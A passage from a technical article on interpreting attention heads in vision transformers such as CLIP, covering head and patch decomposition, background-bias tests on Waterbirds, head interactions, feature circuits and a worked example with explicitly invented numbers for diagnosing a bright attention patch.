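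Some last-layer heads made predictions worse. The model classified a photograph of an overskirt as a fence. In head 9, CLS attended to a fence in the background, and removing the head raised the probability of the correct class. In the same head, CLS attended to the face in a photograph of someone wearing sunglasses and a jersey, and removing the head lowered the probability of "sunglass". So whether head 9 is harmful depends on the image.

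*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) searched for harmful heads in CLIP. In a Base model with 144 heads, removing the worst one raised mean recall in a retrieval task by up to 1.2%. The best of 144 results will look good partly by chance, but removing all the apparently harmful heads together gave further gains on several test subsets.

### Splitting CLIP's output by head and patch

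The residual stream is a sum, so the final CLS vector can be split into what each layer added. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use this to divide CLIP's output among its heads and patches. Leaving out layer normalisation, the contribution of token i through head h in layer l is

c_i,l,h = P A_i W_VO x_i

Here x_i is the token's vector as it enters the layer, A_i is the weight that CLS gives it, W_VO combines the value and output matrices, and P maps the result into the space that CLIP's images and captions share. Adding these contributions over tokens gives one head's contribution, and adding them over layers and heads gives one patch's. The dot product of either sum with a caption's vector measures how much that head or patch helps the image match the caption.

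Gandelsman and colleagues first replaced the direct contributions of whole layers with their averages over ImageNet. Doing this for all the MLPs lowered ViT-L's accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12% and ViT-B/16's from 70.22% to 67.04%. Only the last four attention layers had a large direct effect.

These results don't show that the model can do without its MLPs or early layers, because the test leaves their effects on later layers in place. For example, when Jiang and colleagues switched off the few MLP neurons that create outliers in an OpenCLIP model, the model lost much of its accuracy. A measure of direct effects can't detect this kind of dependence.

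Gandelsman and colleagues described what each late head does using a pool of 3,498 captions. For each head, they chose the caption whose direction captured the most variation in the head's output, then removed that direction and repeated the search. The chosen captions share a theme for some heads, such as shapes, colours, places or numbers of objects, but have no clear theme for others.

The contributions of individual patches also make good object masks. On 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn masks, the overlap (IoU) was 54.5, compared with 47.5 for Chefer and colleagues' method and 43.8 for raw attention. Overlap alone would show only that the maps are plausible, but the values on these maps are also parts of the sum that forms the output. However, a late patch token can contain information from elsewhere in the image, so a bright patch doesn't show which pixels it came from.

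The bias test used Waterbirds, a dataset that places cut-out birds on land or water backgrounds. CLIP tends to misclassify birds on the wrong background. Gandelsman and colleagues used the captions to identify heads that respond to places, and replaced the direct contributions of these heads with their averages. The table gives the accuracy (%) for the worst-performing combination of bird and background:

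| Heads replaced | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Ten random heads (best of five trials) | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Place heads | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

Replacing the place heads improved ViT-L by 25 points, but replacing random heads improved it by up to 10, so perhaps 15 points are due to the choice of place heads. These heads were chosen using captions rather than test results, so the gain is good evidence that the model relied on the background through them. ViT-H improved much less, so either its place heads matter less or the background also affects its answers in other ways.

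### Interfering, collaborating and redundant heads

*Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes four roles for heads. Expert heads respond to a narrow region relevant to the task. Collaborating heads cover different parts of an object, such as a dog's ears and eyes. Interfering heads often attend to unrelated background, and redundant heads attend to much the same regions as other heads.

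The numerical evidence for interference comes from Waterbirds, where removing the interfering heads from an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 raised worst-group accuracy from 47.0% to 60.1% and average accuracy from 76.6% to 83.3%. Removing random heads instead gave 49.9% and 76.2%, averaged over five trials. The 13-point gain in the worst group is close to the 12 points that Gandelsman and colleagues achieved with a model of the same size. But "interfering" describes a head's effect on a particular task, and the same heads might be useful for recognising landscapes.

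The evidence for redundancy is weaker. In the paper's examples, removing redundant heads hardly changed the model's attention maps, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads visibly distorted them. But heads with similar maps can pass on different information, because each has its own value matrix. For example, one head might extract a dog's colour and another its shape.

A direct test of how two heads A and B interact is to remove them separately and together:

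interaction = drop(A and B) − drop(A) − drop(B)

If removing either head lowers the dog score by 0.1 and removing both lowers it by 2.0, the interaction is 1.8, and the heads can probably substitute for each other. If removing either head lowers the score by 2.0 and removing both lowers it by the same amount, the interaction is −2.0, which suggests that neither head is useful without the other. An interaction near zero means their effects add up.

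For a ViT with 144 heads, this means testing 10,296 pairs. In language models, *Causal Head Gating* avoids testing every combination by learning an adjustable gate for each head, then classifies the heads as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant. *Head pursuit* reports that editing as few as 1% of heads can reliably suppress or enhance a chosen concept in the output, in language tasks, image classification and captioning.

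### Circuits made of features

Since a head may do several things at once, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, look for smaller units. They use sparse autoencoders to rewrite the residual stream at every layer as a combination of features, such as "green" or "round". They then estimate how much feature u affects the class score m through a feature d in the next layer:

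I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) (∂d/∂u) (u − u₀)

Here u₀ is the feature's median activation over the dataset, so the formula estimates the effect of resetting u to a typical level. The method builds a circuit by starting from the most important features in the last layer and working backwards.

When the researchers removed everything outside the circuits, the circuits preserved on average 94% of the class score for ImageNet images in a supervised ViT, 85% in DINOv2 and 82% in CLIP. Random circuits preserved about 30% or less. In the circuit for a Granny Smith apple, features for green appear first, then features for round shapes, and by layer 9 a feature specific to this kind of apple.

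Another circuit showed that the model's "freight car" score depended partly on a feature for graffiti. Kim and colleagues identified one such shortcut feature for each of seven classes, using a single image per class, and removed it. The model became better at distinguishing images of the object from images with only the misleading feature (AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904), while its ImageNet accuracy hardly changed (84.9% to 84.8%).

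This is strong evidence that the output depended on those features, but it reveals little about attention maps. The method averages each feature over all tokens and skips the attention layers, so it can't show which patch or head carried the information about graffiti. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't explicitly explain what attention does.

### Narrow tests and general behaviour

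A test on one dataset may reveal only one of a head's functions. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used a tool for examining heads in language models to study a head that earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line of text. On a broad range of text, it also attended between the two parts of years such as 1776 and between the pieces of long words. They conclude that a head's general behaviour rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

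Another example from Luger and colleagues resembles the problem of a bright patch in empty sky. A head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the seemingly unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the token for "a", and the later head responded to that information. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

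These results come from language models, but the last-layer head that attended to a fence in one photograph and a face in another suggests that the same caution applies to vision models. A head identified as a "background head" on Waterbirds should also be tested on ordinary photographs.

### Five questions about one bright patch

The following questions can help to identify what a suspicious bright patch represents, starting with those that are easiest to answer:

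1. Does it recur at the same place on other images?
2. How large is its value vector?
3. Can a probe read the patch's own pixels from its token?
4. Does removing its contribution change the output?
5. Does that change depend on the object?

In a hypothetical 12-layer ViT with 196 patches, one head in the tenth layer has CLS give 0.6 of its attention weight to a patch of blank sky in a photograph of a dog on a lawn. All these numbers are invented.

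In 1,000 other photographs, the brightest patch is at this position 14 times, compared with about five expected by chance. Position therefore has little influence, because a sink with a fixed position would be there in most of the photographs.

The patch's value vector is 0.9 times as long as the average in this head, so its contribution has a length of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the other tokens have values of average length, they can contribute at most 0.4 together, so the patch isn't a no-op sink.

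A linear probe trained only on tokens like this one reconstructs the patch's pixels with 85% of the error it would make by always guessing the average patch, compared with 30% for ordinary tokens. Most of the information about the sky patch itself is therefore gone, at least in a form a linear probe can read.

The next step is to replace the value vector that CLS receives from this patch, without changing the attention weights. The table shows how far the dog score stays ahead of the next class:

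| Value vector from the patch | Lead of "dog" |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 |
| Zero | 4.1 |
| Average over bright patches in other photographs | 4.4 |
| Bright patch from another dog photograph | 5.8 |
| Same patch, with the dog painted out of the photograph | 4.5 |
| Same patch, with an equal area of lawn painted over | 5.9 |

Replacing the zero with the average value recovers only 0.3 of the 1.9 points lost, so the other 1.6 depend on the token's content for this image. Adding random vectors of similar length changes the lead by only 0.2, so the drop isn't just what any disturbance would cause.

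The last two rows give the results for the fifth question. For each, the researcher runs the model on an edited photograph, saves the sky patch's value vector, and inserts it into the run on the original. Painting out the dog causes a drop of 1.5 points, nearly all of the image-specific effect, while painting over the lawn causes a drop of 0.1. The sky patch therefore stores information about the dog that the model uses. The bright spot is an artefact because it doesn't represent the sky, and the model isn't using the sky as a shortcut.

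*CIGMA* (Maliha and Hougen, 2026) also compares the influence of object and background. It measures how altering the foreground or background of an image changes the predicted probabilities, and uses the differences to calculate a Background Influence Ratio.

Other answers to the same questions would lead to different labels:

| Value length (relative to average) | Own pixels readable? | Effect of replacing the value | Label |
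|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Either | None | No-op sink |
| 0.9 | No | Zero lowers the lead, but the average restores it | Broadcast sink |
| 0.9 | No | The average lowers the lead, and the effect comes from the dog | Stored information about the object |
| 1.1 | Yes | The average lowers the lead, and the patch shows the dog | Attention to the object |
| 1.1 | Yes | The average lowers the lead, and the patch shows a watermark | Shortcut |
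| 1.1 | Yes | None, even with similar heads removed | No sign that the output depends on this patch through the head |

The answer to the first question doesn't determine any of these labels, because sinks and heads that attend to objects can both favour a fixed place. A recurring location is mainly a reason to swap position embeddings and see whether the bright spot moves.

If replacing the value has no effect, other parts of the model may still have compensated for the change. To check this, the researcher should compare the patch's direct effect on the dog score with the total drop in that score, then repeat the test with similar heads removed.

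The label also applies only to this patch in this head. Another head multiplies the same token by a different value matrix, so a patch that acts as a no-op sink in one head can pass on information about the dog in another.
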